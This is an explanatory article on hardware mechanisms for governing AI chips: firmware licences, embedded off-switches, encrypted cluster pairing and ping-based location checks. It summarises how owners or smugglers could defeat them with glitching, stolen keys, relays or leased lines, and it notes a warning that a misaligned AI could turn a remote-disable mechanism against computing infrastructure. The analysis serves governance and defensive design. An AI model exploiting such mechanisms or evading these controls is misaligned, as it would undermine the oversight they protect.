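# Remotely updatable access rules in AI chips and the risks of the update channel

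## What is a remotely updatable access rule in an AI chip?

An access rule in an AI chip is a condition that the chip or its firmware checks before the chip does some or all of its work. The condition might be that the chip is in a permitted country, or that it holds an unexpired permit. The rule is remotely updatable if somebody can change the condition after the chip has left the factory by sending a message that the chip can verify as genuine, without physical access to the chip. The update channel consists of the keys, servers, network and on-chip checks used to send and verify that message.

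AI chips here means accelerators, such as the widely used Nvidia H100, which do the bulk of the arithmetic for training and running AI systems, mostly in data centres. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that such chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, while a single leading developer may train on more than 100,000 of them. Rules on these chips could therefore reach the largest AI projects without affecting phones and laptops.

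### The parts

Firmware is the software that starts a device and manages its hardware, running beneath the operating system and anything the user installs. An access rule is usually located in the firmware or in a small security processor beside the main one. An owner who could load their own firmware could delete the rule, so the chip needs a way to distinguish genuine firmware from altered firmware.

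Digital signatures let a chip that holds its maker's public key check that the maker signed a file, even if the file arrives over a hostile network. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and gives out a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for the file, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. If even one character of the file changes, the signature no longer matches.

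With secure boot, the chip checks the firmware's signature at start-up and runs the firmware only if the signature is the maker's. Secure boot alone would still accept firmware from before the rule existed, because that firmware is also genuinely signed. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only increase, and the chip rejects any firmware whose version number is below the counter. The counter must be kept in memory that the owner cannot reset, such as fuse memory, which consists of microscopic links that a current burns out permanently. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) proposes a permit scheme built from roughly these parts and argues that a maker could use a firmware update to add it to chips already sold.

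Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the firmware it is running. The chip signs with its own private key, and the recipient checks the signature against a public key the maker has on record. Confidential computing protects data and code while a chip is working on them, so that even the people who run the machine cannot read them. It uses attestation to show a customer what kind of machine is about to receive the data. Nvidia built confidential computing into the H100, but Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, point to a lack of independent security testing of such features on accelerators.

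Chip companies developed most of this technology to protect a device's user from outsiders. An access rule is meant to restrict the user, who has physical access to the chip and unlimited time to tamper with it.

### Maker, operator, owner, customer

The maker designs the chip and signs its firmware. The operator is the party, or group of parties, whose signature the chip accepts on permits and rule changes. The owner, usually a data centre company, has the chip and runs it. People would normally say that this company "operates" the data centre, but here it is always called the owner. The customer rents computing time from the owner and may be in a third country.

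One firm could be both maker and operator, but most proposals split the roles. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which a regulator renews each chip's permission and the chip's maker handles the administration. Petrie thinks makers should probably not decide who gets permission, because a company that fears bad press for refusing a customer has a conflict of interest. The maker's servers could still deliver the permits.

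Whoever signs the firmware holds part of the operator's power, regardless of who has the legal authority to grant permission. In Petrie's design, the regulator's public key is stored in the firmware, where the maker's signature protects it from tampering. The maker could therefore sign a new version of the firmware containing somebody else's key.

The operator can also be a group of parties, or just the owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can enforce rules. It leaves open who sets the rules, which could be anyone from the owner alone to a quorum of states. Rules set by the owner can be useful because the owner could lock the chips to a rule for a fixed term, with no way to revoke it early, and use the chips to prove this to a competitor who has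 done the same.

Customers have the weakest position. They sign nothing, and their work stops if the chip stops. Cloud companies can already cut customers off with ordinary software, but a rule in the chip also binds the cloud company and stays with the chip when the company resells it.

### An invented example

Later sections return to the following invented case. An American maker sells 10,000 accelerators to a data centre company in Malaysia. The US government has approved the company for any civilian use, and the company rents the chips to customers around the region. The operator is a licensing office in Washington. Eighteen months later the government narrows the approval. The company may keep the chips and continue renting them out, but no longer for very large training runs, the long computations that produce new frontier models. The company has done nothing wrong, and its chips are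 in daily use on the other side of the world.

### What the chip can be made to do

The licensing office's options depend on what the maker built into the chips. In the mildest designs, the chips only report information. They can attest to their firmware or sign a count of the computation they have done. Servers in known places can also time the chips' replies to work out the maximum distance to the chips, which is called location verification. If the office learned of a forbidden training run this way, it would have to respond with letters, fines or a ban on further purchases. Petrie and colleagues argue that chips set up only for verification give states no new coercive power. That seems right about coercion in the narrow sense, but reliable reports would be very useful to a government deciding whom to punish.

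Location restriction goes further by putting a chip into a restricted mode when it cannot confirm that it is in an allowed place. It is meant to counter smuggling, and would do nothing in the Malaysian case because the chips have not moved.

A licence is a signed, limited permission to compute, which the chip checks and uses up. (The literature also calls this "offline licensing" or an "operating licence".) When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the next licence arrives, so an office can shut down a data centre by sending no more licences. The owner controls every cable into the building and could block a "stop" command, so Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable form of remote off switch. The drawback is that the chips shut down whenever licences stop arriving, even if the cause is a broken server. For the Malaysian company, a general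 licence is also too broad, since withholding it would stop the permitted rentals along with the forbidden runs. A narrower design would require a licence only for particular actions, such as very large training runs.

In the most extensive version, the chip enforces a full set of rules, including conditions on the work itself. It could block any operation that takes a training run past a set amount of computation, or halt training until the model has gone through a safety test. O'Gara and colleagues describe a simpler condition, an adjustable cap on how many chips may exchange data with one another. Each chip checks the cryptographic identity of its neighbours, and only a trusted party such as a regulator can change the cap. This suits the Malaysian case best, because the office can sign a lower cap that makes large training runs impractical while smaller jobs continue.

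Rulesets are also the hardest of these controls to build, because the chip has to identify what kind of work it is running, and some kinds can't be distinguished at the chip level. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching a computer system for flaws, where the computation looks the same whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

A ruleset can have an expiry date, which gives owners a reason to install the next one. When the ruleset expires, the chip either stops working or falls back to a baseline ruleset. This baseline is restricted but usable, and might allow small clusters and a list of models already judged safe. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights because it limits how much an operator can take away.

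### General rules and case-by-case permission

These controls differ in whether the operator can single anyone out. A ruleset would generally be the same for every chip, so it is hard to aim at one company. A licence is discretionary because somebody decides for each owner whether to issue the next one. Petrie and colleagues class location restriction as discretionary, even though it looks like a general rule ("not in these countries"). Whoever runs the reference servers can decide which places are allowed and, if the chips identify themselves when they call, can ignore a particular chip's calls.

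In the Malaysian case, the general route would be to lower the cap for every chip sold under the same class of approval. The company would not be singled out, but data centres elsewhere that raise no concerns would also lose capacity. The case-by-case route would change the terms for these 10,000 chips alone. The office could then act on facts that no chip can detect, such as a failed audit or the names of the customers, but it could also put pressure on the company over a trade dispute. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, treat discretionary powers as a possible supplement to international agreements that otherwise rely on verification or shared rules.

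The distinction between the two is imperfect. An operator could write a general rule whose conditions only one owner in the world meets, and the chip could not detect this.

### Why not fix the rule at the factory?

A maker could avoid the update channel by building the rule into the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues discuss one such design, the "fixed set", a group of chips with fast connections to each other and only slow ones to anything outside. The owner knows at purchase exactly what the chips will and won't do, and there is no rule-changing key to steal.

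Some chips in a large cluster are always failing, and the owner needs to replace them. Even if nobody wants to change the access rule itself, the set of chips it permits therefore needs a secure way to be updated. O'Gara and colleagues list how to do this as an open question.

Policy also changes within the life of a chip. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how the US imposed sweeping restrictions on exports to China in October 2022, tightened them in October 2023 by extending licence requirements to dozens more countries, and expanded them again by December 2024. The rules were therefore revised twice in about 26 months, while O'Gara and colleagues assume that an accelerator stays in use for around three years. CNAS adds that chips and algorithms keep improving, so a model with a given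 dangerous capability needs less and less hardware. A cap that was sensible on the day of sale becomes too loose. A fixed cap could also turn out stricter than the danger warranted, and nobody could then relax it.

Chips can also be diverted after sale. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A fixed rule against running in China would have blocked their use there, if the location check worked. It would not help if chips were stolen and used within a permitted country, or if the list of permitted countries changed. Under the licensing scheme Petrie describes, an inspector can report missing chips, and the regulator then stops issuing licences for them.

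The broadest argument for updatable rules is that they could help with dangers nobody has identified yet. Petrie would let regulators delay all licences if a new AI system turned out to have a very dangerous capability. O'Gara and colleagues argue that flexible tools are worth more than specific ones because new hardware takes years to reach production, so a mechanism designed only after a danger appears will come too late. This is probably the strongest reason for wanting changeable rules, but it should also make buyers the most uneasy, since they would have to accept a mechanism whose eventual use no one can state at the time of sale.

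### Where the proposal came from

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, asked the public for technical ways to limit the use of exported chips in training large AI models. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) introduced the term "on-chip governance" and suggested that changes in export regulations could be delivered to chips as software updates. In its outline design, every high-performance data centre chip has a hardened security module. The module blocks the chip if its firmware is out of date or if it lacks a current licence where the rules require one. The manufacturer or a regulator renews the licence periodically. CNAS argued that this needs neither secret monitoring nor a back door, and estimated that leading firms would take 18 months to four years to secure it adequately.

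Five weeks later Sastry and colleagues described a similar mechanism. A co-processor on the chip holds a signed digital certificate, firmware updates change the policy on permitted uses, and a chip whose certificate has lapsed stops working or slows down. They were much warier of the idea, calling technical enforcement of this kind highly speculative and offering it as a direction for research. They warned that a mechanism for disabling chips remotely creates security and privacy risks and invites abuse of power, and that an attacker, or even a misaligned AI system, could use it against computing infrastructure. They concluded that it may be warranted only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and then only for a narrow set of uses.

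The same year, Reuel and colleagues listed updating a chip's governance firmware during operation, while keeping it resistant to attack, as an unsolved technical problem. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a design with flexible rules, which require deployed chips to accept updates. An attacker who can get an update accepted can switch the rules off, so the chip must accept only updates that the authorised parties have signed. Signatures don't protect against a stolen key, or against an authorised party that signs something it shouldn't. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues still considered it an open question whether anyone could adjust the limits on a chip's connections remotely, after manufacture, without creating weaknesses that a moderately resourced attacker could use.

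## How can a chip be bound to an authorised user?

### Why an "off" signal fails

A chip's owner can block a signed stop command sent to end a user's access. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, adds that stolen or smuggled chips are harder to disable, because nobody knows where they are and they may be in a shielded room with no internet connection.

A chip cannot detect an off command that has been blocked. A designer could fix this by making the chip stop unless it receives a weekly message confirming that no off command has been issued. That message would in effect be a licence, because it would permit the chip to run for only a week.

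In all workable designs, therefore, the chip does nothing useful by default, and the operator licenses a limited amount of work at a time. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, like the handle a train driver has to keep holding down to stop the brakes coming on. An owner gains by blocking a stop command but loses by blocking a licence, so the operator can leave delivery to the owner, whether by network, email or memory stick. The owner can't alter the licence without invalidating its signature, but can still try to use it twice, copy it to other chips or disable the chip's licence check. Most of the detail in the designs below is there to prevent this.

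### A licence that the firmware checks

CNAS and a team at RAND, a US research organisation, both proposed licences of this kind in January 2024, and CNAS noted that some commercial hardware already uses them. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock certain chip functions. In a 2024 paper, Petrie works out the simplest version for AI accelerators.

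The licence is a small file with three fields, and the regulator's signature covers all of them. The device ID names one chip, so a copy of the licence won't work on any other. The licence ID is a serial number that increases with each new licence. The allowance is a number of clock cycles, the ticks that synchronise a chip's circuits. Petrie's sample licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 GHz (1.7 billion cycles a second) uses up in about 6.8 days.

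At start-up, secure boot checks the firmware, and the firmware then looks in the chip's memory for a licence. It runs these tests:

- The device ID must match the chip's own.
- The licence ID must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
- The allowance must be a reasonable number, for example not a negative one.
- The signature must match the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.

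If no licence passes, the chip requests one and does not compute. If one does, the chip writes the licence ID into permanent memory before adding the allowance to its meter. If it added the allowance first, an owner could cut the power before the ID was recorded and use the same licence again.

The meter counts down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. The owner can store several licences in advance so that a long job isn't interrupted. None of this needs a network connection. The owner of an isolated data centre could collect the chips' device IDs, email them to the regulator and carry the licences in by hand.

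Petrie meters clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they convert easily into time, which a regulator can write into a rule. Chips usually have several clocks, and the firmware could compare them to detect tampering. If the comparison failed, the chip would have to penalise the owner, for example by discarding the rest of the licence. Otherwise the owner could keep trying. The RAND team considered other measures, which O'Gara and colleagues list, including energy, data sent to memory and the number of multiplications. These would reveal more about the kind of work, but Petrie wanted only to switch chips on or off.

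### How many licences can a chip remember?

The chip's record of used licences has to survive a restart, and the owner must not be able to replace it with an older copy. Ordinary flash memory fails the second requirement. Petrie suggests using unused bits in the fuse memory that already holds the rollback counter, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits.

Suppose a chip has 100 spare bits and each licence burns one. Over five years, the chip can accept a new licence every 18 days on average. Each licence has to hold about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles, nearly three times as many as Petrie's sample. With only 10 spare bits, each licence would have to last six months. A regulator who stopped issuing licences might then wait six months for the last chips to halt, and longer if owners had stored extra licences.

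Restarts make this worse, because a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence. If a chip on 18-day licences shuts down once a month, it uses one full licence, starts a second and loses the last third of it. At two licences a month, the 100 bits run out after 50 months instead of 60. A regulator would have to allow for this, either by making each licence longer, which weakens the off-switch, or by requiring chips with more fuse memory.

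An owner who expected a cut-off could also save up licences. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more only after receiving attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones.

He also describes a version for chips that have no suitable memory. At start-up the chip produces a request containing a nonce, a random number used only once. The owner forwards the request to the regulator, and the chip accepts only a signed reply to that request. An old reply doesn't fit a new request, so the chip needs no record of past licences. However, the regulator has to answer every time a chip restarts, and the owner can't keep a spare licence for emergencies.

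Petrie thought a firmware-only proof of concept might take three months and a more robust version six, though he called the estimate rough because chip makers don't publish the relevant details. He expected the job to be easier than Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, which had to recognise a type of work, whereas a licence check only has to count.

Because one program does all the checking, an attacker could unlock the whole chip in any of three ways. They might interfere with the wires that carry the count, arrange the work so that the firmware rarely compares the meter with the allowance, or disable the halt itself. Petrie could offer no general defence against the last of these, because it depends on how the maker implements the halt.

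### Thousands of small off-switches

Petrie (2025) proposes spreading the check across thousands of small circuits on the chip, which he calls security blocks, to avoid a single point of failure. Each block has its own random number generator, signature check and allowance, and controls a small piece of logic that the chip can't do without.

That piece of logic can be very simple. In one example, a block routes data around the chip, sending a packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. If the block has no allowance, it stops routing. An unlicensed chip would have thousands of stopped blocks, and one would be enough to spoil a calculation.

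A block goes through the following cycle:

1. When the power comes on, the block sets its allowance to zero.
2. It generates a nonce, which the chip passes to the operator, probably through the owner.
3. The operator signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, raises the allowance by a set amount.
5. Each operation the block performs lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops.

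The chip also needs some ordinary circuitry to collect the nonces and distribute the licences, but this part doesn't have to be secure, because each block is designed as if everything outside it were hostile.

The blocks take up little room. Engineers have built compact circuits for checking signatures with about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. They may still be hard to fit in, since thousands of extra circuits in the data paths complicate the chip's physical layout. A faulty block could also stop legitimate work.

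Repeated nonces are not a realistic worry. An old licence would work again only if a block generated a nonce that it or another block had generated before, and a 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Petrie estimates the number of old licences by assuming 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips, and two licences per block per day for five years. His footnote gives the total as 36 × 10¹², but those factors multiply to 3.65 × 10¹², which makes the chance that a new nonce matches an old one about 10⁻²⁶. The printed total fits the 10,000 blocks per chip he uses elsewhere, which would make the chance about 10⁻²⁵.

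The slip makes no practical difference, because even if an attacker could make a block draw a billion nonces a second for five years, the chance of a match would be about one in 60 million. An attacker would do better to bias the generator so that its numbers became predictable, and Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness to prevent this.

In the Malaysian example, 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would have 100 million blocks. At two licences a day for each block, the office in Washington would have to produce about 2,300 signatures every second for this one customer. Computers can do that, but the private key would have to be in constant use, which makes it harder to protect from theft. Petrie puts the nonce data leaving each chip at about 10 kilobytes, though 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each would come to 160 kilobytes. Petrie also concedes that owners of isolated data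 centres may worry about what else could leave with this data.

A power cut would also be more disruptive than under the firmware design. Every allowance in the building would return to zero, and stored licences would not work because the blocks would have drawn new nonces. But the owner would find it harder to hoard allowances, since a chip could build up a large one only if the operator granted it, and would lose it at the next restart.

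### How much do the extra blocks add?

Petrie argues that an attacker has to defeat thousands of embedded blocks without damaging the chip, which reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once.

The argument is convincing for attacks that have to deal with each block separately. One is glitching, in which the attacker disturbs the voltage or fires a laser at the chip to make it skip a check. Glitches are unreliable even against one circuit, and the blocks could run their checks at random moments so that a single pulse wouldn't disrupt them all. Another attack uses a focused ion beam, which can cut and redraw a chip's wiring. The features on advanced chips are smaller than most of these tools can resolve, and an attacker would need thousands of edits on every chip. Petrie's goal is to stop the unauthorised use of 10,000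 chips or more, with a secret billion-dollar project as the main opponent, so a laboratory that unlocked a few chips after months of work would not defeat it.

Having many blocks helps much less against an attack that works on all of them at once. If the blocks share a design, a logical flaw in one will be present in all 10,000. An attacker with a stolen signing key could get past every block on every chip that accepts signatures made with it. An attacker might also find a route through the chip that no block controls, which would make the number of blocks irrelevant. Petrie recommends auditing the finished layout for such routes and mixing several block designs on each chip, including some that use no public-key cryptography.

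In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) also raises the concern that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. Petrie, however, allows for an enclosure as an additional layer.

The operator also can't verify which chip a nonce came from. The main design stores no secret in the blocks, so an attacker has nothing to extract, but without a secret a block can't sign its nonce. An approved owner could therefore submit nonces from smuggled chips in place of its own. The owner wouldn't gain any computing time overall, because each licence used on a smuggled chip is one fewer for its own chips, but the operator would be wrong about which chips it had switched on. The chip's existing security processor could sign the nonces to show where they came from, though the operator would then depend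 on a single component again.

### Blocks without public-key cryptography

A future quantum computer might be able to forge the signatures that the main design relies on. Petrie would therefore also include blocks that use symmetric cryptography, where the block and the operator share a secret key. The maker stores a 256-bit key in each block's antifuses, which are tiny connections that a high voltage makes permanent. The operator uses the same key to answer the block's nonce. This puts a secret on the chip that an attacker could find, so each block needs a different key, and the operator has to guard a copy of every key.

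Another variant uses no cryptography. The maker fills each block with 10,000 secret bits and gives the operator a copy. The block's nonce specifies 50 positions, and a valid licence is the 50 bits stored there. Because each licence reveals some of the secret, Petrie would issue licences monthly and allows for 100 of them over five years. At worst they would reveal 5,000 bits, or half the total. An attacker would then know about 25 of the 50 bits in a typical request and have to guess the rest. That would take roughly 2²⁵ attempts, or a little over a year at one attempt per second.

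The estimate is too generous if the attacker can get a new nonce for each guess, perhaps by restarting the chip, because some requests will be mostly for bits the attacker has already seen. With half the bits known, the chance of getting any one bit right is three in four, and the chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million. At one or two seconds per attempt, the search would take three to six weeks. However, 100 random requests would overlap and reveal closer to 4,000 bits than 5,000, which lengthens the search to between two and four years. Designers could easily strengthen the block by requesting or storing more bits. As Petrie presents it, the block looks useful as a backstop to the other blocks but too weak to stand alone.

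Petrie also sketches a block with no random number generator, because a generator's quality is hard to verify. The nonce is the block's ID followed by a count of the licences it has used, which the block records by burning one antifuse per licence. Daily licences for five years need fewer than 2,000 antifuses, which a new design can easily include. The firmware version had only 100 spare bits for the same counter. The new block's weak point is the high voltage needed to burn an antifuse, because an attacker who cut off that supply might stop the count from advancing.

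### Has anyone built one?

The embedded off-switch exists only on paper, and Petrie calculated its size from published figures for the component circuits. Ansari classes on-chip metering, including Petrie's blocks, as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. He also repeats CNAS's estimate that chips with such mechanisms would take four more years to become widespread after leading firms had developed them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) states that offline licensing doesn't exist on current hardware, and that it could be added to chips already sold only if they came with certain firmware.

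*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a working device that does something related on a much smaller scale. It is a gate between an ordinary processor and an accelerator that lets through only jobs a separate authority has approved. The gate was built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can rearrange after manufacture. The authority encrypts each job together with a sequence number. The gate holds back the whole job until it has checked it, and accepts only a number higher than the last. Like Petrie's firmware, it records before it releases, marking the approval as used and then starting the accelerator itself.

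In tests with a small language model, the gate let through all 21,000 jobs that the authority had approved and blocked all 14,700 that El-Hadedy had tampered with or sent a second time. The checking delayed the start of each job by about ten microseconds, or about two milliseconds per pass of the model, which takes 210 jobs.

The result shows that a hardware gate can enforce single-use permission on an unmodified accelerator with little delay. El-Hadedy excludes physical attacks, so the result is not evidence that the gate would resist a hostile owner. He also has to assume that untrusted software can't reset the gate, because a reset erases its key and its record of past jobs. His tests cover faulty or compromised software on the main processor, whereas Petrie's paper considers an opponent who has the chip on a laboratory bench.

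### Pairing chips with each other

A different approach leaves individual chips usable but restricts which other chips they can work with. Training a frontier model takes thousands of accelerators exchanging data at high speed, so this limits what an unauthorised user can do with the chips, though it doesn't identify the user directly.

The simplest form is the fixed set, which Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed in 2024. O'Gara and colleagues describe a group of this kind, or pod, whose chips would test for changes such as altered firmware or an extra chip on the network, and would disable themselves if they found one. A thief who took a few chips from a pod would have little use for them in large-scale training, but one who took the whole pod could use it as the original owner did, since a fixed set needs no further permission from anyone.

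*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* does the pairing with encryption. The second processor in each sealed enclosure, called the guarantee processor, controls the encryption of everything that leaves it. The chips form a cluster as follows:

1. Somebody declares a map of the cluster, listing by device ID which chips will send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor reads from the map which chips it has to send data to.
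3. It obtains those chips' public keys, either from an outside approval system or from a table stored locally.
4. It generates a random session key for encrypting all the data it sends.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session key, checks if necessary that it has approval to communicate with the sender, and uses the key to read the incoming data.

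A chip outside the cluster can receive the traffic but can't decrypt it. The slow public-key steps happen only once, and a faster symmetric cipher encrypts the data. The report estimates that encrypting all traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between accelerators, would take the equivalent of about 3% of an H100's computing power. Dedicated circuits might reduce that.

The choice in the third step decides whether an operator has any control. With a local table, which the maker would normally supply, the owner can build clusters from any chips in the table without telling anybody. With an outside approval system, the owner must declare each cluster before starting work, and the system can refuse approval or limit time and bandwidth. A time-limited approval is another form of withheld permission, but when it expires the owner loses the cluster, not the chips.

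An attacker may need to compromise only a few chips to get around pairing, whereas running 10,000 chips without licences requires unlocking all 10,000. The compromised chips can serve as a bridge between two clusters that are meant to stay separate. Each cluster can train its own copy of a model on part of the data, so the bridge has to carry only the averaged corrections between the copies. In the encrypted design, a compromised chip also holds the session keys of every chip that sends to it, so an attacker could read those chips' data or forge messages from them.

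Techniques for training over slow connections are also improving, which reduces the value of limiting fast ones. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to weaken licensing less than it weakens limits on clusters, because a chip needs its licence however slowly it communicates with other chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* is more favourable to fixed sets, which it says directly block the communication that one such technique, DiLoCo, depends on. Whether they do probably depends on how slow the outside links are. A fixed set that left enough bandwidth for ordinary business would also leave some for distributed training.

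### What can the operator change after sale?

| Design | What can change after sale | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence | Whether each chip gets another licence, and for how much work. New firmware from the maker can change the regulator's key or the rule itself. | The device ID and the number of spare fuse bits |
| Embedded off-switches | Whether each chip gets another licence, and for how much work | The operator's public keys and the logic in every block |
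| Fixed set | Nothing, unless designers find a secure way to replace broken chips | Which chips belong to the set, and how fast they can communicate with others |
| Encrypted clusters with outside approval | Which chips may form a cluster, for how long and at what bandwidth | The encryption hardware and the enclosure |

Protection against attackers also restricts the operator, most clearly in the embedded off-switches. Petrie's design builds the public keys into the circuit at manufacture, so that nobody can load a wrong one by accident or on purpose. If the government later moved licensing to another body, the old body would have to hand over its private key, because the chips could never accept a new public key. With the firmware licence, the maker could send an update containing the new body's public key, which is more convenient but relies on the maker.

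In the Malaysian example, neither kind of licence can single out the very large training runs, because both treat all computation alike. The office could only refuse the next licence, which would shut everything down. Under the firmware design, that would take up to 18 days plus the length of any stored licences. With embedded blocks that need two licences a day, it could take about half a day, although Petrie suggests licences lasting days to allow for network failures. The fixed set would help only if the maker had chosen a small enough pod before the sale, when the company still had approval for any civilian use.

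Encrypted clusters fit the new rule best. The approval system could refuse clusters above a certain size, and the company's smaller customers would notice no difference. But the office would have to be able to run the system, and the company would have to tell it about every cluster. Petrie suggests, as future work, that later versions of his blocks might accept licences only for particular models or workloads, which would give licences some of the same precision.

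### A chip recognises keys, not people

None of these designs can identify the person using the chip. When a chip accepts a licence, it has verified that somebody with the right private key signed a message for this device or this nonce. Any information about the user comes from an official's earlier decision, which was based on an application form.

The same holds on the operator's side. A chip can't distinguish a regulator from someone who has stolen the regulator's key. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which uses offline licences in a scheme for governing AI agents, concludes that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority, whatever the law provides.

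Unauthorised users can gain access to licensed chips through ordinary business. The approved company might be sold, and its new owners would keep receiving licences until officials in Washington updated the file. An employee might lend or sell an account. Most simply, the company might rent out its chips, and the licence would cover whatever a customer ran on them. The chip cannot distinguish between customers. Giving each customer a separate key wouldn't solve this, because customers can share keys too.

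Closing these gaps requires checks on people. Ansari discusses know-your-customer rules, like those for banks, under which a cloud company must verify who its customers are, who ultimately owns them and what they want the computing power for. He considers this straightforward for a single company, but a customer whom one provider turns away can divide the work among several others, possibly in different countries. A chip-level licence doesn't help, because every provider involved may hold valid licences.

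El-Hadedy's gate checks the job instead of the user. Software allowed to use the accelerator still can't start a job that the authority hasn't approved. On rented AI chips, this would stop an approved customer from switching to forbidden work. But the authority would need to understand each job well enough to judge it, and cloud customers would be reluctant to show their work to a foreign licensing office.

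A licence also doesn't depend on where the chip is. Petrie's 2024 paper notes that smugglers would have to make false licence applications to keep their chips running. That is a real obstacle, but one they have faced before. The smuggler who bought 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company could have applied for licences in that company's name, shipped the chips to China, and then forwarded each new licence by email. Every device ID and signature would have been correct, so only an inspection or a location check would have revealed that the chips had moved.

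## How can a chip be bound to a place?

A smuggler can get past identity checks by forwarding licences by email, but a location check also tests distance. It measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer means the chip is near.

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, proposed this method for enforcing export controls. A later guide with the same title explains how to run the method in practice.

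### From a delay to a distance

The check needs a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known site. A single measurement goes like this:

1. The landmark sends a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The ordinary processor (CPU) in the chip's machine receives the nonce and passes it to the chip, because most accelerators can't run the network exchange themselves.
3. The chip signs the nonce with its private key, and the CPU sends the reply back.
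4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key.

Call the round-trip time t, the time the chip spends processing p, and the speed of the signal v. The signal was travelling for t − p, and it had to cover the distance d twice, so:

d ≤ v(t − p)/2

Light in glass fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose the reply takes 12 ms and the landmark treats the processing time p as zero. The chip is then at most 200 × 12 / 2 = 1,200 km away if the whole route is fibre. Radio and laser signals can travel at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so the limit for any route is 1,800 km. With a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, even the 1,800 km limit would narrowly rule out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is about 1,900 km away.

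Ignoring p is the cautious choice because it can only make the limit too large, but the excess can be considerable. If signing takes 5 ms, the fibre limit grows by 500 km. The landmark could subtract a known signing time, but only if no chip can sign faster, since a faster chip would appear nearer than it was.

### Adding delay and removing it

An owner who wants to hide a chip's position can delay its replies for as long as they like. This increases t, so the chip may appear farther from the landmark than it is. To make the chip appear nearer, the owner would have to make the signal arrive sooner than physics allows.

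A fast reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur therefore proves that the chip isn't in Shenzhen, but a slow reply doesn't show which city the chip is in, because it could also come from Kuala Lumpur over a congested connection. An operator can confirm that chips are in permitted places but can't expect to catch one in a forbidden place, since a smuggler would never let the chip reply quickly to a nearby landmark.

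Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that an owner can easily disable location pings or route them through proxies. Proxies can indeed fool checks that look up an internet address. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips at addresses registered in China, but warned that the hardware could be elsewhere, with a proxy or tunnel routing its traffic through China (The Vanguard USA, *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, 2026). But a proxy doesn't defeat a timing check. If a computer in Malaysia relays each nonce to a chip in China and waits for the signature, the detour delays the reply. Hoefer's point about disabling the pings is much harder to answer, and is discussed later in this section.

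The relay does succeed if the smuggler has copied the chip's private key. A computer in Malaysia could then sign replies immediately while the chip worked in China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this as the main security problem with location checks. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by measurable quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, which are weak evidence that the method could distinguish one chip from a million others.

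A subtler way to gain distance is to lease a private, nearly straight cable. Internet traffic rarely takes the straightest route, so the distance limit from physics is usually much too large. The guide therefore has the landmarks ping one another first, to learn what delays are normal over known distances, and then fits a curve that about 95% of the measured distances fall below. If the curve shows that ordinary traffic covers only half the distance that fibre allows, a 12 ms reply would give a limit of 600 km. A smuggler with the private cable could then reply in time from twice as far away.

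According to the guide, such attacks are possible but expensive and at risk of detection. The expense may not deter a large smuggler. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that US authorities arrested a man on 1 October 2026 on a charge of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. Someone with that much hardware at stake could afford a leased line. An operator could use the calibrated curve to decide where to look more closely, and the physical limit to decide whether a chip's location has been proved.

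### Several landmarks and a border

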